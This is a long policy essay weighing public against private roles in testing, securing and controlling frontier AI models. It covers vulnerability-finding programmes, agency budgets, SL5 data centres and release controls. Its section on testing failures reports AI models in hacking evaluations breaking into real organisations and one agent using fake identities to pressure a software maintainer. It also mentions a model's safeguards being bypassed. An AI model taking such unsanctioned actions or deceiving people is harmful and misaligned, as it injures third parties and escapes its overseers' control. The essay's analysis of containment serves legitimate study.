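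Maintainers of curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, published 34 of the reports they had received from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, they had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. Cornelißen, who runs a much smaller AI scanning service, checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 issues the service has reported. The service has an interest in that comparison, but firms do save time by leaving checks to volunteer maintainers.

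VulnCheck also notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and infers that the danger is exaggerated. But a successful defence would also keep this number low if maintainers repaired the flaws before attackers learned of them, so the number is weak evidence either way.

AI companies can write a patch, but it protects no one until the people running the software install it. Ji and Lohn argue that installation is the harder job, particularly for power stations, waterworks and other infrastructure where systems are fragile, staff are few and operations can't stop for repairs. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports that between 86% and 97% of open high- and critical-severity flaws were more than 90 days old at 1,293 companies in data from the security vendor Detectify. The share makes companies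 look slower than they are, because flaws that are fixed quickly drop out of the count. It still suggests a large backlog that faster discovery would lengthen.

Glasswing supports the claim that firms find flaws quickly. Getting repairs into use is slower and depends more on the systems' owners than on whether a developer or an agency found the flaw.

### Hiring, buying and changing course

Anthropic expanded Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 200 in eight weeks. It first required partners to keep their findings confidential, but within about a month it let them publish, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. In October it introduced three levels of access for vetted security teams. The Hacker News reports that, on a set of 50 hacking tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for teams with access for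 defensive work, and none for teams authorised to test systems by attacking them. The model completed 34 of the tasks for this last group.

The main American agencies have been short of people and money over the same period. CISA, the civilian cyber agency, lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, between President Trump's return to office in January 2025 and August 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). Most of the cuts came in 2025. The acting director announced a plan in March 2026 to hire about 300 people, but six months later roughly 250 candidates were still waiting for security clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

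Those 250 would replace about a quarter of the people who left. *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) reports that the president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million from CISA, which could mean 900 more layoffs. In October the agency set out a year-long schedule for reviewing its capabilities, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Anthropic redesigned Glasswing in half that time, although changing one company programme is easier than reviewing an agency that advises 16 sectors.

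Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That was about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget in November 2026, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports. Anthropic's credits for Glasswing were worth up to ten times CAISI's yearly budget, though at the company's own prices, and Irregular's funding would have covered that budget for eight years.

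Besides lacking money, CAISI has struggled to keep a director. In April the government hired one and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and by November the head of its parent institute was also serving as acting director. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, so at least one of the firms it tests doesn't regard private testing as a substitute for the centre's work.

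The figures show that CISA and CAISI lack capacity, but not that agencies are bad at this work. Ji and Lohn argue that the federal government created the gap by cutting agencies such as CISA, and that AI companies then took on responsibilities that should be the government's. If they are right, citing the gap as a reason to prefer companies uses the result of a budget decision to justify that decision. A fairer test would judge an adequately funded agency, and the well-staffed UK AISI comes closest to being one.

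Congress could also change its mind. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI until 2032, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on how many critical technical experts it could hire.

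A bigger budget would not eliminate all government delays. Kraprayoon, who wants more public money for this research, warns that ordinary bureaucratic processes could leave federal efforts permanently behind, and recommends fast grants and more flexible contracts. Security clearances take time no matter how much an agency pays. But they also help keep out disloyal insiders, a threat that a system at SL3 or above should stop, and a firm that hires in two weeks has probably vetted its new employees less thoroughly.

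Pay is the part of this argument with the least recent evidence. Frontier developers can offer salaries and shares that agencies can't match under civil service pay scales, so agencies plausibly lose candidates to them. CISA's staff losses, however, include both people the government fired and people who quit, and Greig doesn't say how many left for better-paid jobs.

The most durable objection to agencies may be that their capacity depends on politics. A later government can undo in months what an earlier one spent years building, and a centre that loses two directors in a year will struggle to keep specialists whatever its budget. UK AISI is only a few years old, so British experience doesn't show whether an agency's capacity can last. It does suggest that the problem is more a lack of political commitment than an inability of public employees to do the work.

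### What paying customers test

A company that sells a useless tool should eventually lose its customers, but an agency can keep a useless programme going as long as it has a budget. Glasswing offers a rough comparison of how people treat findings they asked for and ones they didn't. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which businesses use to scan their own code. In the first three weeks, its users patched more than 2,100 flaws. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

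Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who controls the code. A business can change its own software at once, while a volunteer has to work through a stranger's report. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of payment. It fits the idea that a tool works better when its recipients wanted the results and have the staff to act on them, which could also be true of a free government service.

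Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners credits, so their heavy use of the model doesn't show what they would have paid for it. A better test of the market comes afterwards, when the price is $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Customers also judge some qualities of a security product better than others. A buyer soon notices if a scanner raises too many false alarms or slows down programmers. A failed defence against espionage is much harder to notice, because a spy who copies a file of model weights leaves the original in place.

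## What governments have that firms lack

A developer may never notice that a foreign intelligence service has copied its model weights, but an intelligence agency can sometimes find out by spying on that service. Governments also have hackers who use the methods of hostile states, legal powers to investigate people's backgrounds, buildings approved for secret work, and tax revenue to spend on things no customer will buy. People who favour public development argue that firms can't get these assets for themselves. But a government can lend some of them to firms, so this argument doesn't settle who should do the work.

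### What the state can lend

Security companies learn about attackers mainly by investigating break-ins at their customers. Intelligence agencies can also intercept the attackers' messages and break into their computers, so they may learn of an operation before it starts. Nevo wants American agencies to set up a programme on state threats to AI systems, with regular reports to companies, emergency warnings and faster security clearances for key employees. The Commerce Department would map the supply chains of AI hardware and software, including the shipping routes where someone could tamper with equipment.

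An agency can share a conclusion more easily than the evidence for it. Suppose an informer in a foreign intelligence service tells the agency that the service has bribed an engineer at a company's data centre. If the agency names the engineer, the company can act, but the foreign service may realise that it has an informer. A vaguer warning protects the informer but leaves the company with hundreds of people to investigate. Firms can therefore get some of this knowledge from the state, but collecting it has to remain the state's job, and officials will sometimes withhold the most useful details.

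Nevo also proposes quarterly attacks on strategically important AI systems, led by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA. Their red teams would use zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. They would break into buildings, deceive employees, and log in with an insider's credentials to see how much damage a rogue employee could do. Developers would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

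The state can lend a company a red team, keeping the team's tools secret and sharing only the findings. But an exercise can still expose the tools. The company's logs may record the attack, and its engineers will want the software's maker to fix the flaw the attack used. That fix would close one of the agency's ways into foreign networks. Agencies therefore have a reason to leave their best methods out of such exercises.

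Nevo argues that commercial testers can't replicate advanced state techniques. AI has probably narrowed that gap for software. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that two OpenAI models broke into UK AISI's hardest test network, devising new techniques as they went, and that the better one's median run cost $168. A private red team with such a model may be able to do research that used to need a state's specialists. The model is less help with recruiting a spy at a chipmaker or intercepting a shipment, and a private firm can't lawfully do either.

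Vetting is easier to share with firms, because the state can keep its files and give the employer only a decision. Nevo wants CISA to develop a screening process for AI staff with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most federal background checks. The process might need exceptions to employment law. His precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose rules cover workers at privately owned nuclear power stations. According to a RAND study, protecting research ideas from the most capable states could also mean restricting employees' travel, remote work and communications.

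Under these measures, developers would lose some of their staff, because American security clearances normally require citizenship and frontier developers employ many researchers from abroad. Moving the work to a government laboratory wouldn't avoid the problem, since staff there would need the same clearances.

The state can also provide land and buildings. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) looks after America's nuclear weapons and owns some of the country's most closely guarded sites. In July, NNSA (2026) chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt AI data centre, with its own power source, at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Being on a government site doesn't give a data centre SL5 protection, which depends on the machines, the building and the staff. NNSA's Los Alamos laboratory has instead installed frontier models on its own supercomputer,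 Venado, and works with Nvidia and OpenAI.

Governments can share some of their engineering knowledge with almost no downside. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and CAISI, bases its guidance for AI data centres on high-performance computing, a field in which government laboratories have decades of experience. Anti-tamper technology, which stops someone with physical access to a chip from extracting its secrets, is more sensitive. Nevo notes that the government has declined to share some of it before. Foreign laboratories could also get hold of chips on general sale and take them apart to study any technique built into them. He still wants agencies to license or release what they can, and to set up test facilities where specialists attack AI hardware.

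Money is the easiest asset to hand over, since the government can pay a firm to do the work. The lack of a commercial buyer is therefore a reason for the government to fund the work, but not to carry it out itself.

### The SL5 data centre

An SL5 data centre would need nearly all of these assets at once. Nevo thinks no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. He proposes building one that can do both, in three stages.

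| Stage | Who leads | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | CAISI, Defense Department, Energy Department | Assess existing sites for conversion; work out building requirements, legal powers and ways of running the facility |
| Small prototypes | Defense or Energy Department | Build pilot facilities that run trained models but can't do pretraining, the first and largest stage of training |
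| Full facility | Defense or Energy Department, with Homeland Security and Commerce | Build with AI developers, chipmakers, cloud providers and specialist construction firms, for tens of billions of dollars |

The government would own the full SL5 facility and a partnership would run it, as at national laboratories such as Los Alamos, where the people who design nuclear weapons work for a contractor. The Defense Department would provide physical security, and intelligence agencies would handle counterintelligence.

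The prototypes would let engineers test equipment and train staff before the expensive stage. They could also run models for government users and, in an emergency, house any model found after training to need much stronger protection. By then, however, the weights would have spent weeks or months on less secure machines, and moving them would not help if someone had already stolen a copy.

The prototype stage may need no new inventions. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology is enough to build an SL5 facility today if it only runs finished models. Its designers would divide the system into strictly separated parts, use data diodes (devices that let data travel in one direction only), and prove mathematically that the most important components behave as intended.

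In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. The new design is less ambitious than a full AI development site, because its software is fixed, its connections are limited and few people may enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that its constraints rule out many other uses. RAND also asks for detailed design work and prototypes, so the claim that the facility can be built now still rests on engineering judgement.

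The largest technology companies each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on ordinary data centres, and an SL5 site would replace some of that capacity, so the price alone doesn't explain why a firm wouldn't build the full facility. The net cost to a developer is the extra spending on security plus the lost online sales, while much of the benefit would go to others. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists a developer's competitors among those a breach would harm. It also predicts that companies will put many AI data centres outside the West, where energy and permits are easier to get but the sites are especially vulnerable to attack.

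A government could pay a developer to build the site. It would still have to supply the vetting and counterintelligence, but it could do that at a privately owned building. The better reason for public ownership is that several developers may need the same facility. OpenAI would be reluctant to keep its weights in a building that Anthropic owned, and a neutral owner would avoid that problem. A private company could be that owner, but it would need a customer willing to commit tens of billions of dollars.

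Nevo wants the country to have the option of moving developers into such a facility later, without asking them to move now. The study and prototypes would preserve that option for a small part of the total cost. If AI turns out to matter less for national security than he expects, the government can stop before the third stage. Choosing when to begin that stage is difficult. If the government waits until the need is obvious, it will be years late, but if it starts early, it may commit tens of billions to a building designed around chips that are out of date when it opens.

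### Claims that only the state can do it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further than Nevo in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He argues that AI systems will soon automate AI research and then rapidly become far more capable than people. He expects such systems to decide the military balance, which would lead China to direct its full espionage effort at them. He argues that defending against this would require air-gapped data centres guarded like military bases, researchers with security clearances working in secure rooms, and constant test attacks by the NSA. He concludes that only the US government has the experience and infrastructure to do this, and he predicts some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028.

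Aschenbrenner's list of defences is close to the SL5 draft standard, so many security specialists would accept that part of his argument. The last step is weaker, because defence contractors already run secure rooms with cleared staff under government supervision, and AI developers could do the same if the government vetted their people and tested their defences. Aschenbrenner expects the project to be something like a joint venture between AI developers, cloud companies and the government. He compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, in which private engineers do most of the building. He mainly wants the state to take control of the project.

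The argument also depends on his forecast. If AI progress were slower or the military advantage smaller than he predicts, a national project would have the drawbacks of isolation without the benefit that justified them. Nevo's staged plan depends less on the forecast being right.

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, by Sitaraman and Pascal of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, calls on the government to own and run data centres, cloud services and AI models alongside private ones. Its argument doesn't require AI to surpass people. The paper also calls on the government to regulate the private companies like public utilities. Sitaraman and Pascal would consider separating chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers, much as railways were once barred from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried.

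Supporters of public development argue mainly that it would keep the government independent of private suppliers. Elon Musk, whose company runs the Starlink satellite network, acknowledged withholding service to thwart a Ukrainian attack. An agency that relied on one AI company could face a similar refusal in a crisis, or have to pay whatever the company charged. If the government could do the work itself, its suppliers would have to offer better prices and deliver on time. Its staff would also be better at judging what the suppliers sold.

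Public ownership would bring only partial independence, though. Sitaraman and Pascal accept that a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, and a public data centre would buy from the same companies. The three early federal efforts at public AI that they describe all rely to some extent on private companies. For example, a contractor built and operated the Pentagon's AI platform. Sitaraman and Pascal take this reliance as a reason to spend more, but it also suggests that real independence would be expensive. Judging suppliers' products is much cheaper, because an agency needs skilled testers and access to models but doesn't have to train a rival model.

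Sitaraman and Pascal also argue that public employees in a classified facility should be the first to handle the most dangerous models. The facility would help contain the models, and its staff would have no commercial reason to release them early. However, whoever trains a model handles it first, so the government would have to train frontier models itself or take over the training. Firms also sometimes resist commercial pressure, as Anthropic did when it held back Claude Mythos Preview.

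Defenders of large AI companies reply that a bigger public role would slow American firms and help China. They cite Bell Labs, the famously inventive research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, as proof that dominant companies innovate. Sitaraman and Pascal answer that AT&T was closely regulated, with set prices and public service duties. The example shows that a regulated company can be inventive, but it lends less support to their proposal for publicly run AI.

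### Testing the claim that agencies are slow

All these plans need agencies that can hire experts and keep up with AI companies. UK AISI is the best available test of whether they can. It began in 2023. According to its progress reports, by February 2024 it had recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford, hired 23 researchers since October, and begun testing models before their release. By May it had more than 30 researchers, had published its testing software for anyone to use, and had announced an office in San Francisco. Its technical staff now number over 100.

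The institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. In 2025 it advertised most technical jobs at between £65,000 and £145,000, including a civil service salary and a technical allowance. That is generous for the British public sector but well below what frontier developers pay. An agency evidently doesn't have to match private salaries to attract skilled people, though it probably has to pay more than the normal civil service scale.

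Part of the attraction may be the chance to study unreleased models from several rival companies. UK AISI has voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and added a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. Companies can refuse this access however much money they are offered, and a company that dislikes the institute's findings can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement.

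The institute's December 2026 test results for OpenAI's models show how it works in practice. Its staff had spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The network had three separately controlled parts, for corporate systems, management and research. Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no network login. To succeed, the model had to obtain the scrambled password of the administrator who controlled the research division's Windows computers.

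GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The models formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier test networks.

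The models had an easier task than the institute intended. A misconfigured router let them disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Zorz also reports that automated software protected the individual computers, but no security team, human or AI, watched for intruders or responded to them. The testers had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small and, unlike most companies' networks, used no cloud services.

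The lack of defenders matters most for judging the danger to real companies. A security team would have many chances to notice an intruder who experiments for 15 hours, and the test can't show whether the models would have gone undetected. The router error matters less for comparing the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol had the same opening available and still failed. But because of the error, nobody knows how often the newer models would have broken into a correctly configured network from outside.

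The result reflects mostly well on the institute. Its staff tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI launched the model, and published the results, including their own mistake, on 1 December. AISI expects to test models from other developers too (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Its work shows that an agency with enough money and access can keep up with the industry, though AISI did not work alone. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

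Moving quickly did not keep the test useful for long. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected the network to last much longer, and the institute now needs a harder one. A private tester would have had the same problem.

UK AISI has been less successful at containing the models it tests than at measuring them. In an experiment it described in April 2026, an AI agent in an isolated test environment worked out the institute's name, identified one of its operators and reconstructed a timeline of its research, despite countermeasures. In July, agents under test attacked real targets outside the institute. Both cases concern security, the skill an SL5 facility would need most, so UK AISI's success at measuring models is weak evidence that a government could build and guard such a facility.

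### The state's own losses

Sitaraman and Pascal argue that the government is generally good at guarding dangerous materials and secrets, including nuclear and cyber weapons, disease samples and classified information. The best-known evidence against this claim is the theft of the government's own personnel files. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which handled background checks for federal jobs, disclosed that hackers had taken records on 21.5 million people. American officials linked the theft to China. Many of the files contained applicants' answers about their debts, drug use, relatives and foreign contacts, and the hackers also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints.

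The government's vetting had created a target for foreign intelligence services, because the information it collected to find out which employees could be blackmailed or bribed was exactly what those services would want. A programme to vet AI researchers would produce similar files, which would be even more attractive because they would identify the people with access to the most valuable models.

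A congressional investigation found in 2016 that the agency's inspector general had warned about weak security for years, and that the agency had been slow to require more than a password to log in. The hackers had used a contractor's stolen credentials. The breach shows that public ownership doesn't guarantee good security, but because it involved failures of basic protection at a civilian personnel office, we can't infer from it how well the NSA or a nuclear laboratory would guard model weights. The government later moved most background checks to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which Nevo proposes should also help screen AI staff.

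More specialised agencies have lost secrets too. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA, so cyber weapons are a poor example of the government's care. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's record is imperfect but thinks no one else is better placed to protect secrets this important. Outsiders can't easily check that comparison, because governments and companies don't announce every theft, and some thefts are never discovered.

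The theft of F-35 designs is mainly evidence about contractors. The fighter was a government programme, but private companies designed and built it and held the plans. According to Ladish, the hackers started with poorly defended suppliers and worked inwards. In 2017 Australian officials described a later case in which a hacker took about 30 gigabytes of data, including unclassified technical information about the F-35, from an aerospace firm with around 50 employees. One person looked after all the firm's computers, and some of its systems still had default passwords.

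Strict rules for the main contractor therefore don't protect information that it has to share with smaller companies. A government-owned SL5 data centre would have the same problem if private firms helped to build and run it. Having government employees run the site wouldn't solve the problem, because they would still buy chips, software and building work from outside.

Model weights are easier to confine than the plans for an aircraft. Lockheed Martin had to share parts of the F-35's design with the many companies that made its components, whereas the weights can stay in one building while people use the model through a restricted connection. The designs of the chips and the building's security systems are harder to confine, because many suppliers would handle them before the facility held any weights. A spy who altered a chip at that stage might not need to break in later.

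## Who can be trusted with the capability

The organisation best qualified for a job may also have reasons to do it badly, or may become too powerful by doing it. OpenAI knows its own models better than any outsider, but it makes money by releasing them. The NSA may be the best American judge of a model's hacking ability, but it also breaks into foreign networks and could want the model for that.

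A tester is independent if the company it tests can't punish it for an unwelcome result, for example by ending a contract or withdrawing access. It is accountable if outsiders can find out what it did, demand reasons and impose a penalty. Power is concentrated when too many decisions depend on one organisation, which can be dangerous even if that organisation is honest and well supervised.

| Who tests | Independence | Accountability | Concentration of power |
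|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None, since its revenue depends on the result | To courts, investors and customers, who see mainly what it publishes | High, since it already controls the model and access to it |
| Paid startup | Partial, since the developer can hire someone else | Mainly to its customers | Low, unless one firm tests most of the leading models |
| Civilian agency | No fees, but often relies on voluntary access | To legislators and the public, if it publishes | Moderate, and higher if it can block releases |
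| Intelligence agency | Strong against companies, but it has its own uses for hacking tools | To courts and legislators, mostly in secret | High, since it already has powers of surveillance and hacking |

Civilian status makes an agency's accountability possible but does not guarantee it. UK AISI publishes its results, but CAISI stopped publishing its research, which left outsiders with much less to judge it by.

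### When a developer pays its own tester

A developer that hires a tester can choose the firm, limit what it tests, set the deadline and influence what becomes public. The tester can please its customer without lying, by picking easier tasks, stopping the search for problems sooner or describing a worrying result in mild language.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, written after a failure in the firm's own tests, describes some of its working conditions. The firm runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually in about 48 to 72 hours. It also delayed its account of the failure until all the customers involved had commented, out of respect for their own processes. Customers evidently affect when the public hears from the firm, and probably how long it can test a model, though neither fact proves that Irregular softened a result.

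The conflict of interest is less serious when a developer wants to find holes in its defences before an attacker does, because it then has a strong reason to hire a strict tester. It has less reason to do so when it will show the result to regulators or customers as evidence that a model is safe to release. A tester's need to protect its reputation gives some protection, because a report from a firm known for leniency would persuade few people. But there are so few frontier developers that losing one as a client could cost a testing firm much of its income.

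One remedy is for developers to pay into a common fund that pays testers at fixed rates, so no developer could pay extra for a more favorable report. But a developer could still choose the most lenient firm unless a third party assigned the testers. That third party would have to know which firms are competent at which tests, and developers would have to show unreleased models to firms they hadn't picked.

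In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists tested these remedies together on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut emissions. Because the remedies were tested together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. Repeating a measurement is also easier with a chimney than with an AI model, although a second tester can rerun an evaluation if the developer gives it access.

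Governments can also do the testing themselves. That removes the fee, but the agency may still depend on the developer for access, as UK AISI does under its voluntary agreements. A legal right to test models might make the agency more independent than a larger budget would. Officials may also have interests of their own, such as helping a national company succeed or keeping a useful hacking tool secret.

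### Two testing failures

In the summer of 2026, a private and a public tester each discovered that models they were testing had acted against real people or organisations. Both had been running capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find hidden information.

Irregular told the models in its exercises that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Some models reached real organisations, treated them as part of the exercise and broke in. In one scenario, Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real website.

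Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to real systems, at three organisations. In the worst case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't notice them until late July, when it checked its records because OpenAI had disclosed a separate break-in by its own models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

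UK AISI's staff had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions listed which networks the agents could attack, but not what they could do on the open internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour and have found no resulting harm.

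The developers have named most of the models involved:

| | Irregular | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Anthropic's models | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an internal research model | Claude Mythos 5 (17 of 19 unsanctioned actions) |
| OpenAI's models | Involved, but OpenAI names none | GPT-5.6 Sol (2 of 19) |
| Meta's models | Involved, but Meta did not specify which | None |
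| Runs affected | 6 of the 141,006 Anthropic reviewed | 10 of 122 |
| Time until discovery | About three months | Three days |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that its model in the British test was Mythos 5. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta said only that Irregular's error had let "one of our models" onto the internet. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that The Information identified Meta's model as Muse Spark 1.1.

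Irregular and Anthropic give partly different accounts of Irregular's failure. Irregular traces all the disclosures to one issue in a single scenario, while Anthropic describes three incidents in three scenarios. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, may be able to settle this. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR eight weeks, access to a wide range of test records, and permission to hear confidential information from employees.

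We can't judge which tester was more careful from the share of runs affected, because the tasks, models and rules on internet access all differed. Both testers ran models without the usual safeguards, and neither had monitoring that could catch this behaviour as it happened. Matthew Mittelsteadt of IAPS called blocking internet access a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely until it has a better process.

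Better instructions may not be enough to prevent a repeat. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if its prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. But AISI replayed its own incident for a study published in October and found that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Testers need barriers that work even when a model doesn't follow its instructions.

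Public ownership didn't prevent the failure, but it may have helped with disclosure. UK AISI published its own report a week after discovering the problem, giving the number of incidents and naming the models. Irregular let its customers speak first, then published an account that named neither them nor their models. One would expect this from a firm that depends on its customers, though ordinary confidentiality agreements could have the same effect. Anthropic's report was also at least as detailed as UK AISI's, so private companies can choose to be open.

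Irregular's error affected models from three leading developers because all three used it for testing. The developers remained responsible even though they had hired an outside firm. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive questioning how the company contains its models and authorises weaker safeguards for tests.

### Government control over releases

Governments can also decide who may use a capability they neither built nor paid for. American officials tried to do so three times between April and June 2026.

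The first dispute was about Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws. In April the White House opposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives security and a shortage of computing power as the reasons. Anthropic answered that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to the programme.

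Ten days later the government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just put on general sale, and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, meant for Glasswing partners. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. If so, the government took a product away from every customer to prevent something other products could already do. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also reports that CAISI tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong.

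Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after the company made security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

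OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the third case. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the launch, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes as the first such request before a model's release. OpenAI first released the model to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default.

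CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company then announced a public launch for 9 July. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had given OpenAI its approval. A White House official replied that no permission was required and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

None of these restrictions appears to have lasted until December. By October, Anthropic was setting its own levels of access for vetted security teams. Anthropic has since put a successor to Fable 5 on general sale (*Claude Fable 5.2*), and OpenAI has released models newer than GPT-5.6. But officials can still make similar requests, and developers may find them hard to refuse. In his August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht argues that developers comply partly because they fear what the government would do if they refused. He thinks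 that after Fable 5, no sensible developer will release a frontier model without consulting officials.

### The NSA or CAISI

In May 2026 the administration was divided over whether spy agencies or the Commerce Department should evaluate new models first, and the NSA was already testing Mythos. Commerce officials resisted a White House proposal to put an evaluation centre inside the intelligence community, according to a Washington Post report cited by Defense One (2026).

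President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave the leading role to security agencies and the Treasury. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Treasury works with the defence and homeland security departments, and they consult NIST, CAISI's parent body. The order also required the NSA to create a classified set of tests to determine which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".

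A developer can refuse to hand over a covered model but can't opt out of the NSA's assessment. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the developer may not learn the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that companies can't see or contest the benchmark. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass it, but also prevents outsiders from finding the NSA's mistakes.

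CAISI still had a role in the work. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that assessments under the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations, and CAISI tested GPT-5.6 and Fable 5's safeguards that summer. But the public learned little from CAISI itself. In June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had directed the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

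The NSA also has a key role in the White House's voluntary testing scheme. CBS News found in September that the scheme's details were still unpublished. In August, the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to all models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for decisions about AI to rest on evidence that others can verify.

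By December the government had announced no final choice between the two agencies. The NSA has the stronger position because it decides in secret which models count as dangerous. CAISI has experience with the developers and does not hack foreign networks, but it has a small budget and an acting director. Britain has partly solved the same problem. UK AISI publishes its hacking tests, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has reviewed the design of a test.

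### Outside evaluators as a counterweight

Leicht thinks intelligence agencies will keep gaining control over AI because the risks are real and politicians will want to act on them. He hopes to limit this by giving some of the power to civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators. His argument about evaluators has three steps:

1. Intelligence agencies justify their control by claiming that only they have the necessary expertise, security and staff.
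2. Once the work is classified, outsiders can't check that claim, so the agencies' control becomes harder to challenge.
3. If outside evaluators are already larger and more capable, officials will struggle to justify building the same capacity inside an agency. Many officials don't want the responsibility and would welcome an alternative.

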